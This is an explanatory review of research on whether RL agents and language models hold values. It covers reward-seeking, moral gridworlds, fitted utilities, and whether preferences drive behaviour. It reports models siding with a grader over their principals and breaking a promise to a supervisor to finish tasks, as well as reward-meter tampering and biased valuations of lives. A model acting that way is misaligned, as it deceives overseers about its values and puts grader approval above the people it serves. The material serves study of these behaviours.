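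### Whether the agent wants the reward itself

Reward accompanies every success in training, so an agent might also learn to pursue reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents usually won't. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

Turner's claim concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, in which the agent doesn't consult the reward when it chooses an action. He argues that reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it. If a cleaning robot is rewarded after recognising rubbish and steering towards it, it becomes more likely to do that again. Reward would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had such thoughts and acted on them.

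Suppose a person trains the cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that earn a lot of it. In Turner's view, training selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most of what people want is something else. Theorems showing that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward assume that the agent tries everything, and Turner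 points out that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

The main dispute is over the choice of algorithm. If the robot that could lock its battery meter at 10 learned by REINFORCE and has never locked the meter, nothing in its training has made it more likely to do so. But if it plans by searching its model for the actions that lead to the highest measured reward, it will lock the meter as soon as its model includes that option. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer gwern, that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

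Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean two things. *Two notions of a goal* separates the measure of success that shapes an agent from the states that the agent tries to bring about. If training stops before the agent goes into use, only the second still guides it, but if the agent keeps learning, as people do, the first continues to shape it while it pursues the second.

If Turner's argument about selection is right, training also can't favour seeking red objects over seeking reward, so the argument doesn't rule out agents that seek reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly treats tampering with the reward as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation. Turner allows that some people care about reward for its own sake, and suspects that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He has since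 accepted that language models are a special case, because they are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, and so could already have thoughts about it for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for such models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, the grader being the process that scores its outputs. As in outcome devaluation, they change a belief away from the task and then look for a change in behaviour:

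1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the users or the company's leaders prefer the opposite.
2. Write a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use the first style.

The test requires the two parties to disagree. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and the models inferred that others shared it. For example, a model that aimed to please the company's leaders read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders must approve of it, and adopted it.

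Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the models sided increasingly with the grader on pure style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

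| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A tester who saw only the 9 per cent would probably conclude that the late version valued honesty.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party. The test usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it makes a small gap hard to interpret. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

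These results don't show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The model that breaks its promise also completes the task, so it hasn't chosen reward over the task. The results on quotation marks come closer, because the only reason to prefer one kind is the grader's supposed taste, but the model still writes the program. The test also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

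### Looking for evaluations inside the agent

An agent's forecasts and its behaviour can point to different goals. The CoinRun agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic forecasts reward. The critic had learned to rate being at the wall at the end of the level highly, while the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic separately and found that its forecasts were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, with no clear difference whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it.

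Whether the agent valued the wall depends on what makes an internal state an evaluation. Butlin proposes conditions for this in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, which asks which AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. Such experiences must be conscious, but his other conditions concern only what a state does, so they can also help identify states that evaluate without any feeling.

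The state must pick out something that is happening or that the agent imagines. It must also motivate an action that implies a stance towards that thing, possibly by changing what the agent learns. The relevant action depends on what the state picks out:

| What the state picks out | Action if good | Action if bad |
|---|---|---|
| An action, such as touching a bruise | Continue or repeat it | Stop or refrain |
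| A state, such as seeing a beautiful view | Pursue it | Avoid it |
| A stimulus, such as a rearing cobra | Approach | Withdraw |

Someone who turns left at a junction out of habit doesn't meet the second condition. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left doesn't imply that the junction is good or bad. Butlin tentatively adds that the state should feed into further processing instead of causing the action directly.

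He applies the conditions to several kinds of system and calls his verdicts initial. In the simplest model-free training, a network processes an input and produces an output, and the training procedure then adjusts the network according to the reward. Because the reward comes after the network has processed the input, the network has no state that evaluates the input in light of the reward. In algorithm distillation, by contrast, a network receives earlier rewards as part of its input and can connect them with earlier observations and actions when it chooses its next action.

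AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a better candidate. Its value network evaluates positions the game might reach, and a good evaluation makes AlphaGo more likely to play the moves that lead there. The evaluation therefore picks out an imagined position and motivates AlphaGo to pursue it. This happens during play, without any reward or learning.

DQN, which plays Atari games, produces a value for each available action. Butlin thinks these values are more like feelings of motivation than experiences of something as good or bad, because they are the result of the whole evaluation and don't feed into further processing.

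The corridor robot could fall on either side of this line. If it stores a value for each cell and looks up where each step leads, it resembles AlphaGo. If it stores a value for each step, it resembles DQN. Both versions go the same way from every cell. The tentative condition may matter for experience, but it seems too strict for values in the sense used here. DQN's numbers rank actions and guide its choice, but they don't provide a separate evaluation of the outcome, which the agent could use if a different action led there.

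Applying the conditions to the CoinRun critic gives a clearer result. During training, the critic's forecasts changed what the actor learned, which Butlin allows as a way of motivating action. After training, the actor selects actions without using those forecasts. The critic still produces a high number at the wall, but because that number no longer motivates action, it is poor evidence of what the finished agent values.

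To test whether an internal state has this role, a researcher can alter it without changing the agent's input and see whether behaviour changes as expected. The channels that Turner and co-authors found in the maze network partly passed this test, since changing them could send the mouse somewhere else. But the channels recorded where the cheese was, not how good it was, so they may have been only a map that the mouse used to approach it. A later section describes how researchers run this kind of test on language models.

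## A worked case of agents trained to value fairness and helping

A tester can see whether an agent reached a coin, but to judge fairness the tester must compare one party's share with another's. Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, asks how designers can put insights about human norms into a form that artificial systems can use. She proposes moral gridworlds, which are simulated environments made of cells, like the corridor, where a reinforcement learner meets situations with moral content and learns to respond to them. The proposal is theoretical, with a design and arguments for it but no results from trained agents.

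### Fair offers in the ultimatum game

Haas's main example, taken from the ultimatum game, is an agent that learns to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing. In the game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In experiments, people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. Haas uses such behaviour as a benchmark for the agent, and grants that the game may track fairness without showing how fairness works.

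She considers two ways to set up the trade-off. The designer can specify in advance how much fairness is worth in money, or use multi-objective learning, which keeps fairness and money separate. She thinks the second becomes more attractive if the agent also has to weigh honesty.

A stripped-down example, simpler than a full gridworld, shows what such an agent would have to sense and what its reward might be. Suppose the agent is the proposer and divides 10 coins. It senses the sum, its own offer, the responder's answer and what each of them receives. Its reward is

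reward = own coins − w × (own coins − responder's coins, if positive)

where w is the weight on fairness. The responder never accepts an offer of nothing, accepts 1 coin 10 per cent of the time, 2 coins 30 per cent, 3 coins 60 per cent and 4 coins 90 per cent, and always accepts 5 or more. With w at 0, offering 4 coins earns 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 on average, and offering 5 earns 5, so the agent offers 4. With w at 0.25, offering 4 earns only 0.9 × (6 − 0.5), or 4.95, so it offers 5.

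Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) study both this game and the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder rejects the offer. If the responder accepts and rejects as before, the best offers are:

| Weight on fairness, w | Ultimatum game | Impunity game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 coins | 0 coins |
| 0.25 | 5 coins | 0 coins |
| 0.75 | 5 coins | 5 coins |

All three agents match the human benchmark in the ultimatum game, including the one that gives fairness no weight. That agent offers 4 coins because responders reject stingy offers. Only the impunity game distinguishes the agent with a fairness weight of 0.25 from the one with 0.75.

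In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), reinforcement learners played the ultimatum game against a simulated responder and learned to adapt to its emotional state. This shows that a learner can master the game, but an agent that wanted only money would also have reason to offer an angry responder and a calm one different amounts.

### Raising the cost of helping

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), including Haas, tried to distinguish such motives in trained agents. Their opening example is someone who volunteers at a charity, perhaps only to impress a date. Asking the volunteer may not help, because people can lie about their reasons or not know them. But if the date goes to work elsewhere or the shifts get longer, a volunteer who came for the date will probably leave sooner than one who came to help.

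The experiment puts a tall agent and a short agent in a simulated orchard with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and digest any fruit, but all fruit looks the same to it. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can see the colours, but it can't reach the trees, can't tell trees from shrubs, and succeeds in only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from a shrub. The tall agent can feed itself without the short one, so it gains no fruit by helping.

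Mao and colleagues count a helping event when three things happen in order:

1. The short agent tries to pick a yellow fruit and fails.
2. The tall agent picks that fruit and drops it.
3. The short agent picks it up and eats it.

Adding a desert between the red fruit and the yellow makes the tall agent give up more to help. It can eat its fill among the red fruit, but it can't eat while crossing the desert.

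Both agents earn reward for eating fruit they can digest. The tall agent's reward also includes a penalty for getting ahead:

reward = reward from fruit − β × max(T − S, 0)

T and S are running totals of the tall and short agents' rewards from fruit, in which each past reward shrinks by 2.5 per cent at every step. The "max" means the penalty applies only when T is larger than S. If T is 6 and S is 2, the penalty is 3 per step when β is 0.75 and 1 when β is 0.25. If the short agent then eats a fruit worth 1, the penalties drop to about 2.25 and 0.75.

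The researchers trained three tall agents: A with β at 0.75, B at 0.5 and C at 0.25. During training, the size of the desert varied between 0 and 15. They then stopped adjusting the networks and counted helping events at sizes from 0 to 20, including sizes the agents had not encountered in training. The agents could still adapt because each had a memory that tracked its current situation.

Agent A consistently helped more than agent B as the desert grew, and agent C stopped helping once helping meant giving something up. This order matches the strength of the penalty each agent trained with. The researchers chose those strengths, so they knew the right order in advance, and the result is mainly a check that the method finds it.

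### What persistence can show

Persistence is evidence of valuing. Suppose helping is worth 6 points to an agent, and each cell of desert means missing half a point of fruit. The agent should help until the desert is 12 cells wide. If helping is worth only 2 points, it should stop at 4. The width at which it stops therefore measures how much it values helping relative to the fruit it forgoes. Psychologists use the same idea with animals, for example by doubling the number of responses needed for each successive reward and recording when the animal quits.

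An agent that helps out of habit, or follows a fixed rule to fetch any fruit the short agent reaches for, would also persist, because it doesn't consider how much effort helping takes. An agent that helps equally often at every distance therefore gives weaker evidence of weighing the outcome than one that keeps helping for a long time and then stops.

Human morality has the same ambiguity. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* builds on the view that people make moral decisions with both a model-free and a model-based system, and notes that researchers have linked the model-free system to following moral rules. On this view, someone who keeps a promise regardless of the consequences may be relying on the model-free system, which doesn't predict what keeping it will lead to this time.

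Mao and colleagues therefore require a second measurement. As the sacrifice required grows, an agent should persist in the morally relevant behaviour but respond sensibly when the behaviour is morally neutral. If the tall agent would cross any desert for a trivial errand, its willingness to cross one to help is weak evidence that it values helping. They didn't run this comparison, and they say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. They suspect the tall agents would behave much the same without the short agent there.

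Another weakness of counting helping events is that a wider desert takes longer to cross, so even an agent that did nothing but help would help less often. Suppose each act of helping takes 10 steps plus the crossing in both directions. In 1,000 steps, such an agent could help 100 times with no desert but only 20 times with a desert of 20 cells. The share of requests an agent answered would be a better measure of its willingness to help.

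The short agent also affects how often the tall agent helps, since a helping event begins with a failed attempt by the short agent. Mao and colleagues trained short agents alongside the tall ones, so agent A may have helped more partly because its partner had learned to signal more clearly. They report only one tall agent at each strength, so chance differences in training could also have contributed. Pairing every tall agent with the same short agents, and training several tall agents at each strength, would help rule out both explanations.

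The tall agent could also reduce its penalty by eating less, instead of crossing the desert to help. If the two start level and the tall agent eats one fruit, the gap shrinks so slowly that the penalties eventually add up to 40β times the fruit's worth, assuming neither eats again and before any discounting. That is 10 times its worth for agent C and 30 times for agent A. An agent that ate less for this reason would narrow the gap, which is one part of fairness, without making anyone better off. A record of how much the tall agent ate would show whether this happened.

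### Which capacities the agents had

The tall agents had most of the capacities on the working list, but some came from the designers and others from training:

| Capacity | Where it came from | What the tall agent had |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Built in | Reward for eating, with a penalty for getting ahead |
| Valuation | Built in | An exchange rate between fruit and inequality, set by β |
| Value prediction | Learned | A critic's forecasts of future reward |
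| Choice among actions | Learned | A policy that weighs eating against helping, even with new deserts |
| Self-regulation | Mostly missing | A gap to keep small, but no condition of its own to maintain |

Unlike the corridor robot, whose battery runs down, the agent has nothing that depletes, so all it loses by crossing the desert is the fruit it misses. The closest thing it has to self-regulation is the gap between the running totals, which works like a set point, except that only deviations in one direction matter.

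The entries for goals and valuation describe the reward used in training. After training, the tall agent acts through its policy and memory, and the experiment doesn't show whether either contains an evaluation of how the short agent is doing. A devaluation test could help answer this. The experimenters could make yellow fruit worthless to the short agent, in a way the tall agent could observe but had not encountered in training, and see whether the tall agent still fetched it.

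### Whether the agent values fairness or only reward

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the agent values reward rather than fairness. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* cites two such arguments. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can produce only preferences based on potential rewards, and Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could exploit its reward function instead of doing what the function was meant to encourage.

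Dewey's point applies well to the proposer with no weight on fairness, which makes generous offers only as a means to money. It applies less well to the tall agents, because for them a smaller gap is part of the standard itself, not a way to get more fruit. The reward is how the designers expressed that standard, and at test time the tall agents adapt to new deserts without a reward signal. Calling this "only valuing reward" also proves too much, since by the same argument a person distressed by injustice would value only the absence of distress.

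Bostrom's worry is the same as in the earlier example of the robot that could lock its battery meter. A tall agent that could edit the short agent's recorded total could set it to match its own, and the short agent would stay hungry. Mao and colleagues' agents couldn't do this, so their helping doesn't show what they would do if they could.

Another reply is that agents can learn to value outcomes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports Haas's suggestion that minds can attach value to abstract things such as equality and justice as well as to food, and that artificial agents might learn to do the same. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* provides some evidence from people. Participants responded to offers in an ultimatum game before and after learning about someone else's preferences. Some offers gave them 10 per cent of the money and others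 gave them 90 per cent. The study reports that people can learn an aversion to both kinds of inequality, including the kind that favours them. Rejecting 90 per cent of the money because the split is unfair is hard to explain as a way of making money, since the participant gives that money up.

This supports Haas's suggestion about minds, but the tall agents are a poor example of it. Their aversion to getting ahead was in the reward from the start, and they learned only how to act on it. *Learning* to value fairness would mean starting without that aversion and acquiring it from experience or from others. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also starts from designer-defined rewards, with different rewards for agents that judge consequences, follow norms or have particular virtues.

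An ordinary reinforcement learner isn't trained to act morally if its reward leaves morality out. *AMULED* describes an environment where an agent has to fetch milk as quickly as possible and meets crying and sleeping babies on the way. An agent rewarded only for the milk ignores the babies. This can be fixed by adding a point when the agent passes through a crying baby's cell and subtracting one when it passes through a sleeping baby's. In this environment, that works better than the learned feedback *AMULED* proposes, but the right amounts are much harder to choose for more complex tasks.

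### Putting several norms in order

The tall agents had one moral concern to weigh against their own meals, but *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to rank several. Its 98 gridworld dilemmas are mostly variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone intervenes at the cost of other lives. The agent's own task is to reach a goal. It loses a point per step, gains 100 for arriving and loses 100 if it is harmed.

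Rosen and colleagues score moral conduct separately. They list norms in a strict order of priority, score from 0 to 1 how well a policy follows each, and take a weighted average. The weights are so unequal that a small improvement on a higher norm counts for more than perfect conduct on all the lower ones. With two norms and a smallest meaningful difference of 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1.

In one dilemma, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, switch the trolley to a track where three die, or push one person in front of it. The formula gives these scores:

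| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch the track | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order of the two norms changes the best choice from switching to pushing. Under the original order, saving two more lives raises the score by only 0.002, so a policy can score close to 1 and still fail seriously on a lower norm. The order isn't quite absolute, because a policy could raise its chance of pushing someone by just under half a percentage point and still get a higher overall score if its score on deaths went from the worst possible to the best.

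Rosen and colleagues trained agents by four methods and compared them with one that moved at random. Their main results cover 14 combinations of a dilemma and an order of norms:

| Method | What it learned from | Range of scores | Beat random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Task reward only | 0.019 to 0.520 | 2 of 14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Task reward, with a limit on moral cost | 0.019 to 0.764 | 1 of 14 |
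| CPO | Task reward, with a limit on moral cost | 0.470 to 0.906 | 12 of 14 |
| Shaped PPO | Task reward minus weighted moral cost | 0.786 to 0.996 | 14 of 14 |

PPO is a common policy-gradient method, and the moral cost is a running penalty for breaking the norms. Plain PPO received no information about the norms, so its low scores show only what happens when a designer leaves them out. PPO-Lagrangian's poor results are more informative, because it did receive the moral cost.

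The most striking contrast came in a dilemma that involved self-sacrifice, where shaped PPO scored 0.996 and plain PPO 0.192. But an agent that moved at random scored 0.955, presumably because it seldom managed to push anyone. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from plain PPO doing harm that random movement would avoid.

When the order placed the agent's own safety below that of humans, CPO and shaped PPO scored almost perfectly on the norm of protecting humans and poorly on the norm of protecting themselves. Plain PPO did the reverse, as expected given that its reward subtracted 100 points when the agent was harmed and nothing when a person was.

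Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent a tragic dilemma, in which two norms have equal force. The designer chooses the order and uses weights to turn it into a single number before the agent learns anything, so an agent that scores well has learned to act on the designer's ranking of the norms. To find out whether it had learned the ranking itself or only what to do in each dilemma, a tester would have to give it a new dilemma in which the same norms conflict, without training it further.

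## Whether language models choose as if they had values

Designers wrote the rewards for the agents in the orchard and the trolley dilemmas, so testers knew which values to look for. Developers train a language model on text and then on ratings of its answers, without writing a ranking of outcomes for it, so testers have to find out afterwards whether its choices follow any ranking.

### Fitting a utility to pairwise choices

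Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Their procedure was:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer, allowing only a one-letter answer.
2. Repeat the question in both orders and record how often the model picks each outcome.
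3. Do the same for many other pairs.
4. Find the utilities that best fit these choices.
5. Test how well the utilities predict the model's choices.

Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program picked the pairs that were likely to be most informative.

The fit allows for some inconsistency. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ (mu), with a variance σ² (sigma squared). The probability of choosing x over y is then

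P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ (phi) turns the number in brackets into a probability. It gives 50 per cent for 0, 84 per cent for 1 and 98 per cent for 2. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should pick the first over the second 84 per cent of the time, the second over the third 84 per cent of the time, and the first over the third 98 per cent of the time. As with Brown and Young's scores, no averages could fit circular preferences.

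Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. The utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, but accuracy here means only correctly predicting which outcome the model picks more often. If the fit predicts that a model will pick an outcome 98 per cent of the time and the model picks it 55 per cent of the time, the prediction still counts as correct.

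A system can avoid circular preferences by following any fixed sorting rule, such as always picking the outcome that comes first in the alphabet. Two other checks are harder to pass with such a rule. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare lotteries, and found that larger models' utilities for a lottery were closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. They also described 20 situations in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good result. Larger models' ratings of the starting points depended more on the results they were likely to lead to, which resembles predicted value in reinforcement learning. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

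When models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, the larger ones tended to discount hyperbolically, as people do, which fits less well with coherence. Suppose an agent values a sum n months away by dividing it by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which it values at about $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at about $470 and $455. If it can reconsider after a year, it will switch to the $1,000, even though nothing but time has passed.

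Some of the rankings are disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives saved. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny having such a preference when asked directly.

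An exchange rate like this can exaggerate a weak preference. If *a* is the same for two countries and their values of *b* differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is exp(0.46/a). When *a* is only 0.2, the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, and the rate is about ten to one. Yet if the variances are 0.5 and the numbers of lives are equal, the model would pick the favoured country only 68 per cent of the time.

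### When the wording changes the choice

A common objection is that small changes in wording, or in the order of the options, can change a model's answers. To deal with order, Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the results. Averaging can hide the effect of order. Suppose a model picks x 90 per cent of the time when x comes first and 40 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 65 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for x, but the model usually picks y when y comes first. A user who asks once gets an answer that depends partly on which option they typed first.

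Changes in wording are harder to average away. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, studied ten models with publicly available weights. The models played a version of the dictator game in which player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a player who cares only about money should offer nothing.

Most models offered close to half. For nearly all of them, the researchers estimated a stronger aversion to inequality than people typically show in such experiments, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. But some models' offers depended heavily on how the prompt described the game. These are the estimated offers when the prompt didn't ask for reasons:

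| Model | Advising player A | Playing A, described in the third person | Playing A, described in the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An adviser might reasonably recommend keeping the money while being more generous with its own, so the first two columns can differ without being inconsistent. The difference between the last two is harder to explain, because the model has the same role and payoffs in both. When the researchers rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same best strategy, both Llama 4 models they tested offered nothing.

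The reasons models gave suggest that some of their apparent fairness comes from imperfectly recalled economics research. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game player A would gain from a refusal. The rewritten versions seem to work partly by keeping models from recalling the literature on these games.

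Cook and colleagues also estimated how patient models are. In one scenario, a model receives unemployment benefit and a job offer each day, and can either accept the job permanently or refuse it and wait for a better one. A worker who maximises income accepts any wage above a threshold, which is higher for more patient workers. Larger models usually had a clear threshold, from which the researchers could often calculate a discount factor. The averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even at 0.8, income received a week from now counts for only about a fifth as much as income received today.

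These estimates varied considerably even for the same model and wording. Compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the job-search version raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below their unemployment benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify.

### Choosing under uncertainty

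When the outcome is uncertain, a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A doctor who rules out a disease may think it unlikely, or may think that missing it would do little harm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated the two by asking models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. The model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If p is the probability of the disease, the expected costs are:

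- diagnose it: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- rule it out: p × the cost of a missed case
- defer: the cost of deferring

Suppose a model rules out the disease when p is below 12.5 per cent, diagnoses it when p is above 50 per cent, and defers in between. At 50 per cent, deferring is as good as diagnosing, so it must count as half as bad as a false alarm. At 12.5 per cent, deferring is as good as ruling the disease out, so it must count as an eighth as bad as a missed case. The model is therefore acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. Since real choices don't follow exact thresholds, Yamin and colleagues used a softmax rule to estimate how heavily the model's choices weighted each outcome.

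They tested four models, two of which were versions of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning, on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. They also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best choice under three sets of costs:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
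|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The costs the models reported predicted their decisions poorly. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but a reported cost that predicts only a quarter of the decisions is still of little use. Some of the agreement in the middle column was also easy to achieve, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, and a low cost of deferring is enough to explain that.

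The last column shows high consistency, but the preferences had changed. When the prompt included a probability, models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake. The probability was the model's own estimate from the same evidence, so an agent with settled preferences would have had no reason to change them. Prompts that specified how heavily to weigh deferring against making a mistake usually moved a model's decisions in the right direction, but sometimes in the wrong one, most often with DeepSeek-R1.

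An agent can choose consistently when a problem is described one way and have different preferences when the description changes. A utility function fitted to a model's choices on one set of prompts describes those choices, and a tester needs to vary the wording to find out how far it applies beyond them.

### Whether preferences change what a model does

Even a stable ranking might have no effect outside the questions that revealed it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the one-letter format, but the models were still only answering questions about their preferences.

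Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested more varied behaviour. They asked five leading models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and used the answers to rank the recipients. When asked to rank 36 of them directly, the models gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers then gave the models other tasks without telling them to act on their preferences.

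When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the models' advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the recipients low. Their stated reasons for refusing varied with the ranking too. Three models said the choice was a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, and in 96 to 99 per cent of those involving the highest-ranked quarter. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model's ranking had affected it.

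The models' preferences did not consistently predict how well they performed. The researchers asked the models yes/no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear pattern. For one of the two that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

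The models also worked on longer tasks, including computer-security challenges, with web search and programming tools. Slama and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks that would benefit a model's five favourite recipients and those that would benefit its five least favourite. They warn that the test could have missed small effects.

The tasks themselves partly explain the contrast between advice and performance. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, so a model can answer both from the same associations without trying to bring anything about. To find out whether a preference motivates a model, a tester needs a task whose content is unrelated to the preferred outcome, but where better work makes that outcome more likely.

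Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving the lives of people or animals. These utilities predicted, on average, 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, each as a competition entry. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the entry won.

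Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome. One came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

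| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any task. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with no promised outcome. A plea for effort did improve the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best.

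This is stronger evidence than Slama and colleagues' null results on performance. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the same experiment, reports that a plea for effort didn't improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. If models already do as well as they can on such tests, a preferred outcome can't improve their scores either, whereas writing leaves more room for variation.

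A reader of that account objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did affect the models' work, though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. Another reader asked how people would behave. The experiment did not test people, and a professional translator might well do equally good work for pandas and for cockroaches.

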